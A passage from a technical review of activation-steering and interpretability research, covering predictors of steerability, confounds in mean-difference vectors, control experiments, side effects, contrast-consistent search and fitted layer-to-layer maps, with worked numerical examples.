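One property is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. In the flattery example, the cosines with (4, 0) are about 0.93 for (5, 2) and (5, −2) and 0.83 for the other two, so the average is 0.88. With letter entries of 3 and −3, the average falls to 0.54, although the steering vector is the same. The other property is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the line through their two means. Braun concludes that steering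 is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, which is further evidence that more than one vector can work.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (September 2026), Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the strength of such relationships across 38 datasets and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the positive and negative groups. In the flattery example, the squared length is 16. The variances of the two entries add up to 2.25 for the positive activations and 1.25 for the negative ones, so the ratio is 16/3.5, or about 4.6. With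 letter entries of 3 and −3, the ratio drops to 0.8.

They compared this ratio with directional agreement, manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension. Manifold capacity is higher when fewer random dimensions are enough to separate the two groups. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences occupy. The table gives each measure's correlation with steerability, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

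| Measure | Range over the six models | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47–0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Across all six models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability and accounted for about 58% of its variation (0.76² ≈ 0.58). The correlation remained after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the dataset, so layers with a higher ratio tended to steer better even within one dataset. A researcher could use the ratio to narrow down the layers before generating any text.

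Part of this relationship may result from how the measures are defined. If a steering vector is twice as long, the same α adds twice as much to the activation, which tends to increase the slope. Doubling the length also quadruples the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. But this can't be the whole explanation, because directional agreement, which doesn't depend on the vector's length, predicted steerability almost as well.

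To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations with a known behaviour direction and many other features as noise. The ratio closely tracked how well the average difference recovered the true direction (rank correlation 0.91). It was weakly related to the number of active noise features (−0.33) and unrelated to how much the features overlapped. This supports the explanation that noisy pairs give a vector that points partly in the wrong direction. The results for real models are correlations and cover only questions with fixed answers. A dataset with a high ratio could still give a vector that makes free-form text less fluent.

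### Other steering methods across 36 models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues ran a much broader reliability test in *Steering off Course* (ACL, 2025). It covered DoLa, function vectors and task vectors, but not Contrastive Activation Addition. DoLa compares the next-word probabilities from the last layer with those from an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability has grown. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with worked examples. The task vector method copies an activation from a prompt with worked examples into a prompt without them.

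They tested DoLa on ten models. On one measure of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. It rose from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B, from the only model family that DoLa's developers had tested, but fell from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. The researchers tested function and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Results varied widely, and many models did not improve even after a search for the best layer.

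None of these methods subtracts activations under one condition from activations under another, so their failures are not direct evidence about the vectors in this section. But they show how misleading a test on one model family can be. That matters here because the reliability studies of mean-difference vectors described above covered at most six models each.

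## Testing what a steering vector has captured

A steering vector contains every consistent difference between its positive and negative examples, whether or not the researcher intended it. Suppose the behaviour adds a vector f to every positive example. Some other property, such as a topic, adds u to a share p of the positive examples and a share q of the negative ones. If everything else is equal on average, the mean difference is

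v = (f + pu) − qu = f + (p − q)u

If the topic occurs in 90% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones, v = f + 0.7u. Steering then adds 0.7u to every activation along with f. The unwanted part disappears only if the topic is equally common in both sets, as the answer letter was in the flattery example.

### When the vector captures the answer label

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied models that judge whether one statement follows from another. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" to everything, so it got all 4,957 contradictions wrong. To correct this, Yuan and Vlachos took the average late-layer activation on questions the model got right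 and subtracted the average on questions it got wrong.

All the successes were entailments and all the failures were contradictions, so for the label, p is 1 and q is 0, and the vector contains the whole difference between the two classes. When the researchers steered only on contradiction questions, accuracy on those questions rose to 100%. But a model that always answered "contradiction" would also score 100%.

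They propose a test called cross-rule transfer, which can tell these two explanations apart:

1. Find related questions that use the same answer labels and that the unsteered model gets right at least 95% of the time.
2. Add the vector on all of them.
3. Measure how far accuracy falls, and count how many of the errors use the label that the vector was meant to make more common.
4. If accuracy stays high, the vector may have improved the model's reasoning. If it collapses towards one label, the vector mainly pushes the model to give that label.

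Adding the vector lowered Llama's accuracy on 500 entailment questions from 99.6% to 40.4%, and in all 298 errors the model wrongly answered "contradiction". A test on unrelated questions, such as trivia, would have missed this because their answers don't use these labels. The timing of the intervention also suggests that the vector promotes the "contradiction" label rather than improving the reasoning. Adding it only at the final label gave the full improvement on contradictions, while adding it only during the model's written reasoning gave none.

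Using the first principal component instead of the mean difference barely helped, and accuracy on the entailment questions still fell to 44.2%. The activations apparently varied most along the difference between the two classes. The problem lies in the examples, so combining them differently can easily produce the same direction.

The study contains two inconsistencies. By the published formula, the vector should point towards entailment, yet adding it produced contradictions. Also, according to the text, no strength corrects the contradictions without harming the entailments, but the accompanying table shows perfect accuracy on the whole benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1. Accuracy collapses only at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. If the table is right, the same vector might have passed at a lower strength.

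### When the vector captures the topic

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a topic confound. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark that scores answers from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept, relevance and fluency. Their mean-based vector was the average activation for one concept minus the grand mean (the average of all the concepts' means). They built it once from examples with a natural mix of topics and once from an equally large set in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic cluster.

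| Vector | Score, natural mix | Score, skewed topics | Cosine with the topic direction, skewed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-based | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Mean-based, with the topic direction removed | – | 0.583 | 0 |
| Contrastive covariance | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

A cosine of 0.849 means the topic accounted for 72% of the vector's squared length (0.849² ≈ 0.72), so steering pushed the model mostly towards the topic. The skew was extreme, so the experiment shows how much a strong confound can distort a steering vector, but not how common such confounds are.

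### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to balance the two sets so that p = q, but the researcher has to think of the confound in advance, label the examples for it and often discard some. Balancing can also be impossible. Llama got no contradictions right, so there were no correct ones to add to the positive set. Yuan and Vlachos suggest both balancing and projection but tested neither.

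If the researcher knows the unwanted direction u, they can remove it from the steering vector, as Zou and colleagues remove a direction from an activation. In the topic experiment, this restored the score to 0.583, but finding u required topic labels. Removing u also removes anything the behaviour shares with the confound. If the behaviour's true direction is (0.8, 0.6) and u is (0, 1), this discards 36% of that direction's squared length.

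Contrastive covariance steering, the method that Xenos and colleagues propose, needs no topic labels. It uses examples of other concepts to find out which kinds of variation are not specific to the target:

1. Subtract the grand mean from every activation.
2. For each concept c, compute a matrix S_c by multiplying every pair of entries in each centred activation and averaging the products over that concept's examples. This matrix gives the average squared activation along any direction.
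3. Take the target's matrix S_t and subtract r times the average matrix of the other concepts. The number r sets the penalty for variation that the other concepts also show.
4. Find the k perpendicular directions that score highest on the resulting matrix (its leading eigenvectors), and keep only the part of the mean-based vector that lies along them.

Suppose the method must keep either a concept direction or a topic direction. The target's average squared activation is 10 along the concept direction and 17 along the topic direction, while the other concepts average 2 and 20. With r = 1, the scores are 10 − 2 = 8 and 17 − 20 = −3, so the method keeps the concept direction and changes a mean-based vector of (3, 4) to (3, 0). A method that used only the target's variation would have kept the topic direction instead.

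In three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, this method beat six other activation-steering methods on all four benchmarks, but a plain instruction in the prompt did better on AxBench. The method requires labelled examples of several other concepts, with enough of each to estimate a large matrix. Five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit, and the score dropped slightly with 50. The researcher has to choose k and r, and using the same values for every concept lowered the AxBench score by 0.14 to 0.19 compared with tuning them for each concept.

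Testing the vector on new formats can reveal a confound that nobody thought of, but doesn't remove the confound. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes function vectors taken from examples of antonyms, some in French and some as multiple-choice questions. When the researchers added these vectors to prompts in another format, the model sometimes gave the antonym in French or answered in multiple-choice format.

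In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built steering vectors from two-option questions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then tested them on open-ended prompts. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

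Only sycophancy increased when steered up and decreased when steered down. For hallucination, steering in either direction had the same effect, so success on two-option questions did not predict how the vector would affect free text.

### Side effects on other behaviours

A steering vector can change many behaviours besides the intended one. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 67 behaviours, such as empathy, refusal and asking for clarification, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (two Gemma and one Qwen).

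A set of test prompts was admitted only if it passed two checks. First, steering a behaviour had to change that behaviour's own score on those prompts. Second, this change had to exceed the largest change in any other behaviour by a factor of 1.5. If a vector for empathy raised empathy by 0.6 points and the next most affected behaviour by 0.3, the ratio would be 2 and the prompts would pass. If it raised the other behaviour by 0.5, the ratio would be 1.2 and they would fail.

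The vectors themselves had to pass only a version of the first check, and 47 to 52 of the 67 did, depending on the model. A vector in the study could therefore affect another behaviour more than its own. Anyone claiming that a vector is specific should apply both checks to the vector too.

Ong and colleagues then steered with each accepted vector at five strengths, and a separate model scored the answers for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured each effect, like steerability, as the slope of the score against the strength. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 per vector. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the vector's usable range of strengths. About 64% of the variation in effects followed one pattern, in which many vectors made answers either more elaborate or more terse.

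Researchers often use the cosine between two steering vectors to guess whether steering with one will affect the behaviour the other targets. In this study, the best version of that measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that cosine is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. A low cosine with the refusal direction was no evidence that a vector would leave refusal unchanged.

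Ong and colleagues could predict side effects somewhat better from ordinary, unsteered text. They fitted a linear map W from the steered layer to a later one, and trained a probe r_j to recognise each behaviour j at the later layer. The predicted effect of vector v_i on behaviour j is

(W v_i) · r_j

Swapping i and j changes this number, so it can represent one-way effects. Its rank correlation with the measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. For the largest tenth of predicted effects, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. The plain cosine was almost as accurate, predicting the direction correctly for 66–75% of its own largest predictions. The size of an effect depended mainly on how easily the affected behaviour changes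 under any steering. These forecasts can help a researcher decide which side effects to test first, but they are too weak to replace the tests.

### What to compare the vector with

Adding any large vector to a model's activations can change its output, so researchers usually compare a steering vector with a random vector of the same length. In Ong and colleagues' small control experiment, random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random vector lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The trained vector's effect was still much larger, but testing one random vector isn't enough to measure how much the effects of random vectors vary.

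Random vectors are also a weak comparison. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested a function vector for English-to-Spanish translation in Llama and one for changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen. They scored each effect relative to that of patching the correct activations into the steered layer and every later one, which they set to 1. In Llama, the translation vector scored 0.82, and no other vector of the same length exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the past-tense vector scored 0.54 and a random vector 0.18, but three other vectors of the same length, including one for a different task, scored 0.61 to 0.67. Comparing the past-tense vector only with the random one would have wrongly suggested that its effect was specific.

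Another common control reverses the sign of a random half of the pairwise differences before averaging, which is meant to remove the contrast while keeping the same texts. With n pairs, this shrinks both the shared difference and the noise by a factor of about √n. Scaling the result back up to the original length enlarges both, so the control can still contain much of the target direction. In *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), 25.3% of these control vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. All the control vectors with a larger effect than the real one had a cosine above 0.80.

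A strong effect from a shuffled vector may mean that shuffling did not remove the target. Shuffled vectors point towards the target about as often as away from it, so their average effect can be near zero even when individual vectors have strong effects. Researchers should therefore report the full distribution of effects, along with each shuffled vector's cosine similarity with the real vector.

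A vector can beat both random and unrelated vectors and still not be specific to the concept in its name. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each was the difference between prompts that asked for the framework and prompts that asked only for a decision and its reasons. The two vectors can be written as

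v_K = s + d

v_U = s − d

where s is what they share and d is what distinguishes them. In three models, d made up only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. The rest closely matched the effect of asking the model to apply an unnamed ethical framework. In the terms of the opening formula, that request is a confound with p = 1 and q = 0.

On eight new moral dilemmas, naming one of the two frameworks in the prompt raised that framework's score and lowered the other's. The two steering vectors changed both scores in nearly the same way, and the difference between their effects stayed below 1/12 of the scale, which Xu and Sun had set in advance as the smallest useful gain. They repeated the main comparison on 24 more dilemmas and got the same result. The same method did produce distinct vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, so it doesn't always fail. Comparison with a vector for an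 unrelated concept would not have exposed the problem, because that vector need not contain the shared component s.

### The minimum set of controls

1. Several random vectors. Raj used 20 for each setting.
2. Vectors for unrelated concepts, built in the same way and added at equal strength. If they work as well as the target vector, its effect isn't specific.
3. A vector for a competing concept, if there is one, with every answer scored for both. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires the target vector to favour the target's words, the competing vector to reverse this and random vectors to do neither.
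4. A fair definition of equal strength. Vectors of the same length can disturb the output by different amounts, so Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, compare interventions that change the output probabilities equally. Raj also matched random vectors to the steering vector in this way, using unrelated prompts. The steering vectors moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while the matched random vectors had almost no effect.
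5. Questions that the model already answers correctly, with the same answer labels, and prompts in a format that the researcher did not use to build the vector.
6. Scores for other behaviours and abilities, including some that played no part in choosing the strength. Raj chose strengths that limited the loss on three benchmarks to 3 percentage points, but accuracy on a separate set of maths problems fell by 10.2 points on average. The fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 individual settings.
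7. A plain instruction in the prompt. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), no activation-steering method offered a better trade-off between the intended effect and the side effects than prompting did, in either of the two models tested.

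## Comparing covariances and layer maps across conditions

Subtracting averages can hide a difference in how the entries of an activation are paired, just as it did in the earlier example with single-number queries and keys. In this made-up example, each condition has two activations with two entries each.

| Condition | Activations | Mean | Variance of each entry | Average product of the two entries |
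|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) and (−2, −2) | (0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| B | (2, −2) and (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | 4 | −4 |

Subtracting the means gives zero, and neither entry varies more under one condition than under the other. But the entries rise and fall together under A and move in opposite directions under B. A covariance matrix captures this, because it holds the average product of every pair of entries after subtracting the means. With a semicolon between rows, A's matrix minus B's is

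(4, 4; 4, 4) − (4, −4; −4, 4) = (0, 8; 8, 0)

The eigenvectors of this difference, the directions it only rescales, are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 8, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue −8. The activations therefore vary more under A along (1, 1) and more under B along (1, −1).

If the prompts come in pairs, a researcher can instead subtract within each pair first and then take the covariance of the differences. This gives another matrix, as Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, point out:

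Cov(h_A − h_B) = Cov(h_A) + Cov(h_B) − Cov(h_A, h_B) − Cov(h_B, h_A)

The last two terms depend on how the prompts are paired. Pairing (2, 2) with (2, −2), and (−2, −2) with (−2, 2), gives differences of (0, 4) and (0, −4), which vary only in the second entry. Swapping the partners gives (4, 0) and (−4, 0), which vary only in the first. A researcher therefore can't use the two separate covariances alone to work out how the pairs differ.

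A researcher can also compare layer-to-layer maps fitted under each condition. The model's weights are the same under both conditions, so the two fitted maps can differ only because the inputs do. For example, if a unit passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, a straight line fitted to its outputs for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 has a slope of 1, while a line fitted for −1, −2 and −3 has a slope of 0. The slopes differ because the two conditions use different parts of the unit's input range.

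### Finding the feature behind an attention score

The query-key contrast that Lee and colleagues use isolates one feature's part in an attention score. To see why, suppose that the query and the key each carry two features, say colour and shape, and that each feature is either +1 or −1:

q = z₁q₁ + z₂q₂

k = z₁′k₁ + z₂′k₂

Here z₁ is the query's colour and z₁′ the key's. The vectors q₁ and k₁ are the directions that store colour in queries and in keys, and the symbols with a 2 do the same for shape. Multiplying every entry of q by every entry of k gives the matrix

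qkᵀ = z₁z₁′q₁k₁ᵀ + z₁z₂′q₁k₂ᵀ + z₂z₁′q₂k₁ᵀ + z₂z₂′q₂k₂ᵀ

The researcher averages this matrix over many cases in which the colours match, then over many in which they don't, drawing the key's shape in the same way each time. If colour and shape are independent and their values balance out, the two mixed terms average to zero. The shape term has the same average in both sets, so subtraction removes it. In the colour term, z₁z₁′ is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, which leaves

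ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻ = 2q₁k₁ᵀ

For example, if q₁ = (1, 1) and k₁ = (2, 0), then ΔC = (4, 0; 4, 0). Singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into pieces, each with a query direction, a key direction and a strength called a singular value. The number of pieces is the matrix's rank. This matrix has rank 1, and its single piece has query direction (1, 1) and key direction (1, 0). Since q₁ · k₁ = 2, matching colours add 2 to the attention score and mismatched colours subtract 2.

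A feature that takes several independent values at once needs several dimensions, which gives ΔC a higher rank. Noise adds small singular values, so Lee and colleagues estimate the rank as the smallest number of singular values whose squares make up at least 99% of the sum of squares. For example, if the singular values are 6, 3 and 0.3, their squares are 36, 9 and 0.09. The first two make up 99.8% of the total, so the estimated rank is 2.

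The method was tested on single attention heads trained on an artificial task with known features. Each example had 16 items, each with two features and one of ten labels. The head received the features of one item and had to find that item and report its label. The method recovered the correct rank of both features whenever the head had more dimensions than the two features needed in total. When the head had too few, it stored the features in overlapping directions, and the estimates were no longer reliable.

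The swapping test that Lee and colleagues used to confirm the directions also becomes less informative as the features take up more of the head's dimensions. A random set of directions then covers most of the key too, so swapping it moves almost as much attention as swapping the feature directions.

They also found that the heads often split a feature into its independent coordinates. The method returns the feature the researcher defined, which may not be the unit the network uses.

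### Categories and boxes in language models

Lee and colleagues then studied attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct that pick out list items belonging to a requested category. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, they compared keys inside the requested category with keys outside it. Each of the five resulting matrices had rank 1, giving one direction per category. Swapping the keys' components along these five directions moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, and had a much larger effect than swapping components along five random directions. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads must also use other features.

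The rank of 1 may not be very informative about the category. If the query is nearly the same in every prompt that asks for fruit, ΔC is approximately that query multiplied by the difference between two average keys. This product has rank 1 whatever the keys contain, and subtracting one average key from the other would give the same direction.

A second task used prompts such as "The hat is in Box O. The jam is in Box Z", followed by a question about which box holds the jam. A head could find the box by its position or by the word "jam". To isolate position, Lee and colleagues always asked about the same object but shuffled the pairs, then compared the box in the matching position with the others. To isolate the word, they changed which object the question asked about and compared the two corresponding boxes.

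Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and the word took up nine or ten. Swapping either part of the key moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. The model therefore uses both order and the word, which a researcher who tested only one might have missed.

The same directions can split a single attention score into parts, because the score is linear in the query. If the order part of the query contributes 1, the word part 3 and the rest 0.5, the total is 4.5. In one example, Lee and colleagues found that a head relied more on the word than on order, though the word part also had more dimensions. If the two sets of directions overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever set the researcher removes first.

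### Testing what a fitted matrix adds

Covariances can also help shape an intervention, as in the projection that reduced a topic's influence on a steering vector. Razdan and Balamurugan tested whether the fitted matrix deserves credit for such an intervention's effect. They changed each activation h by the rule

h → m + β(I − C)(h − m)

where m is the mean activation for examples of a trait such as sycophancy, I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, and β sets the overall strength. C comes from the covariance of the examples, so multiplying by I − C shrinks the directions in which they vary most. But with β = 2, the rule enlarged every deviation from m in all 21 combinations of model and trait. Even the strongest shrinkage, about 17%, left a factor of 2 × 0.83 = 1.66.

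They then set C to zero and kept m and β. The text differed with and without C in 285 of 480 matched pairs of answers. The average trait score changed by between −4.75 and 5.25 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and trait, and all 12 confidence intervals included zero. At this setting, C often changed the wording but had no clear effect on the trait. Comparing the full intervention with the unsteered model would not have isolated the effect of C, because m and β also change the answers.

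### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in 2022 to look for a direction that represents whether a statement is true, without using truth labels. The method pairs each question answered "yes" with the same question answered "no", so exactly one version is right. It first subtracts the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and does the same for "no". This removes the mean difference between the two words. The remaining activations can still carry information about truth, because "yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others.

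The method trains a probe that turns an activation x into a probability σ(θ · x), where θ is the direction it learns and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be its probabilities for the two versions. In the form that Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, studied, training minimises the sum of two losses:

consistency = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

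confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, both losses are 0.01. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are perfectly consistent, but their confidence loss is 0.25. Reversing θ turns 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8 and leaves both losses unchanged, so the search doesn't determine which side of the boundary is "true".

The confidence loss rules out the answer "0.5 for everything". According to Schouten and Bloem, it also steers the search towards directions in which activations vary a lot. Along directions where activations hardly vary, both probabilities are close to 0.5, so every pair looks consistent. When Schouten and Bloem removed the loss and ruled out "0.5 for everything" in other ways, accuracy fell to between 58% and 77% on five datasets where the full method had been 87% to 100% accurate in Llama 2 7B.

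They therefore look for directions in which the two versions are far apart relative to how much the activations vary overall. Let each row of D be the difference between the two activations in a pair, and let X contain all the individual activations. The directions v are the solutions to

(DᵀD − XᵀX)v = μv

In this made-up example, the first entry tracks truth and the second tracks the question's topic.

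| Question | Right answer | "Yes" activation | "No" activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | No | (−2, −1) | (2, −1) | (−4, 0) |

The average difference is zero. For the first entry, the squared differences add up to 32 and the squared activations to 16, so the eigenvalue μ is 32 − 16 = 16. For the second entry, the eigenvalue is 0 − 4 = −4. A positive eigenvalue means that the two versions tend to lie on opposite sides along that direction, as they should for truth, and a negative one means that they tend to lie on the same side.

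This calculation has no random starting point. It matched the original search almost exactly on datasets where 30 runs of the search agreed. Where the runs disagreed, its accuracy usually fell between those of the best and worst runs.

The eigenvalues also help to judge the dataset. If the pairs isolate one feature, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as Schouten and Bloem found for Amazon reviews. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread for the datasets where the original search was unreliable.

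COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning about causes and effects, had two large eigenvalues. The first direction predicted the right answer only 53% of the time. Schouten and Bloem looked at its most extreme examples and found that it tracked sentiment. After a sentence about a host serving dinner, "His guests went hungry" and "His guests were gracious" fell at opposite ends of this direction. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly more than the best run of the original search (68%).

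Eigenvalues can therefore show that a dataset varies more than one feature, but they don't identify the features. One dominant eigenvalue also doesn't prove that only one feature varies. For example, if the positive answer were always the true one, sentiment and truth could share a single direction.

The same calculation can handle several features at once. Schouten and Bloem used statements that placed a city in the right or wrong country, with and without a negation, which gives four conditions. They found one direction for whether the whole statement is true, one for whether it would be true without the negation, and one for whether it contains a negation. The first is an interaction between the other two, because negating a statement reverses its truth.

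### Fitting a map across the layers

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, compared 57 exam subjects by fitting a map to each. They used dynamic mode decomposition, a method from the study of fluids:

1. Run the model on questions about one subject and save the activation after every layer.
2. Pair each activation with the one from the next layer.
3. Find the matrix A that makes Ah_ℓ as close as possible to h_(ℓ+1), over all questions and layers. To keep the fit stable, use only the 100 directions that account for most of the activations.
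4. Compute the eigenvectors of A, called modes. A multiplies each mode by its eigenvalue, so a mode with an eigenvalue of 1.1 grows by a factor of about 2.6 over ten layers. Pairs of complex eigenvalues describe rotations.
5. Keep the 50 modes that contribute most to the activations. The space they span is the subject's "fingerprint".

To compare two fingerprints, Kayal and Dashti measure the angles between the two spaces. The first angle is the smallest one between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on. For example, a floor and a wall share the line where they meet, so the first angle is 0°, and they are perpendicular, so the second is 90°. The distance between two spaces is the square root of the sum of the squared angles, which is 90° in this example.

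The subjects came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, with 100 questions per subject. In Qwen2.5-3B, 72% of subjects had a nearest fingerprint from the same broad category (science and technology, humanities, social sciences or other), compared with 24% expected by chance. In six other models, the figure was between 63% and 74%. When Kayal and Dashti split each subject's questions in half and fitted a map to each half, the two fingerprints were closer to each other than to those of other subjects 97% of the time.

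Kayal and Dashti also tested how well the map predicts the next layer. On five subjects, its average error was 0.190 of the next activation's length, compared with 0.245 for assuming that the activation doesn't change, a reduction of about 22%. They don't mention testing the map on new questions, so overfitting may account for some of this gain.

In the middle layers, the map explained about 99% of the variance. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure is one minus the squared error. If an activation changed by only 10% between layers, a prediction of no change would also score 99%. The map explained less at the last layer (73%) and failed completely at the first.

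### Different processing or different vocabulary

The fingerprints could sort subjects correctly even if the model processed them all in the same way. Chemistry questions contain chemistry words, whose activations point in directions that law questions may rarely use. Suppose that a layer simply doubles every activation. If the chemistry activations vary only in the first entry and the law activations only in the second, the fitted maps are

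A_chemistry = (2, 0; 0, 0)

A_law = (0, 0; 0, 2)

The leading modes are perpendicular, so they differ as much as two directions can, even though the layer does the same thing to both subjects.

Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they didn't compare the fingerprints with simpler descriptions of each subject, such as its average activation or its main directions of variation. These descriptions might sort the subjects equally well without using information about how one layer maps to the next.

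The best evidence for different processing comes from subjects whose fingerprints are closer than expected from their meanings. The nearest neighbours of machine learning were computer science, computer security and econometrics, and Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model uses a similar quantitative computation for all of them. But they measured similarity of meaning from the subjects' names alone, and the questions may share vocabulary, numbers or a format that isn't apparent from the names.

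A fairer test would use the law map to predict chemistry activations, but only in directions that both subjects use. If the law map predicted as well as the chemistry map in those directions, the difference would lie mainly in the inputs. A researcher could also compare prompts with nearly the same words but different tasks.

### Fitted maps and Jacobians

A Jacobian describes how a layer responds to small changes around one activation. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in output i per unit change in input j. A fitted map is the single linear rule that best reproduces the layer's outputs over a whole set of activations.

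The Jacobian and dynamic mode decomposition can produce very different maps even for a simple layer. Suppose a layer adds 10 to a single number. Its Jacobian is 1 everywhere, since raising the input by 1 raises the output by 1. Dynamic mode decomposition has no constant term, so it has to reproduce the added 10 by multiplication. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3 in one condition and 10, 20 and 30 in the other, the best multipliers are about 5.3 and 1.4. The fitted maps differ even though the layer responds to changes in its input in the same way in both conditions. Including a constant term would give a slope of 1 in both.

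A nonlinear layer's Jacobian depends on the activation, so comparing conditions requires averaging it over many prompts. The Jacobian lens uses such an average, but it becomes less reliable as it spans more layers. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, measured this in Ouro-2.6B, which passes its activations through the same 48 layers four times. On a scale where leaving every activation unchanged scores 1, the average Jacobian scored 1.24 across one layer but only 0.13 to 0.3 across more than one full pass.

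The average Jacobian shrinks because the Jacobians of different prompts point in different directions and cancel out, as +2 and −2 average to zero. A condition with more varied prompts can therefore have a smaller average even if the layers respond just as strongly to each prompt.

Averaging the Jacobian preserves some information. In Qwen3.6-27B, reading activations through an average Jacobian spanning 39 layers gave the model's top token only 2% of the time. But for a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the readout still contained "Italy", a word not in the prompt.

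### Which parts of a map the data can determine

A map's modes and eigenvalues are useful for comparing conditions only if another sample of prompts would give roughly the same ones. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, studied this with a more general map:

Ψ(h_(ℓ+1)) = AΨ(h_ℓ) + Bu

Here Ψ is a list of functions of the activation, u is what attention brings in from other positions, and A and B are fitted matrices. A suitable function can make a nonlinear process linear. For instance, the rule that turns x into x² is not linear in x, but it doubles log x at every step. Bernard Koopman developed this idea in 1931, and the operator that acts on such functions is named after him. Kayal and Dashti use the activation's own entries as the functions in Ψ.

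If a researcher mixes the functions in Ψ using an invertible matrix T, A becomes TAT⁻¹, which has different entries but the same eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen proved that the error in the estimated eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of samples, so quadrupling M halves the error.

The proof assumes that the chosen functions' values at one layer are enough to predict their values at the next. In real models this is only approximately true, and more data doesn't remove the resulting bias.

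To test the prediction, Dhor and Chen fitted A separately to each half of the data and compared the eigenvalues. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the largest discrepancy shrank as M^(−0.51), close to the predicted M^(−0.5), although the median discrepancy shrank more slowly. In GPT-2 Small, the largest discrepancy shrank as M^(−0.29), so four times as much data reduced it by about a third.

The eigenvalues also depend on how the researcher treats attention. Dhor and Chen treat it as an outside input, u, but the model computes it partly from the same activation. When they removed the part of u that was predictable from the activation, the eigenvalues changed by five to nine times the typical difference between two halves of the data.

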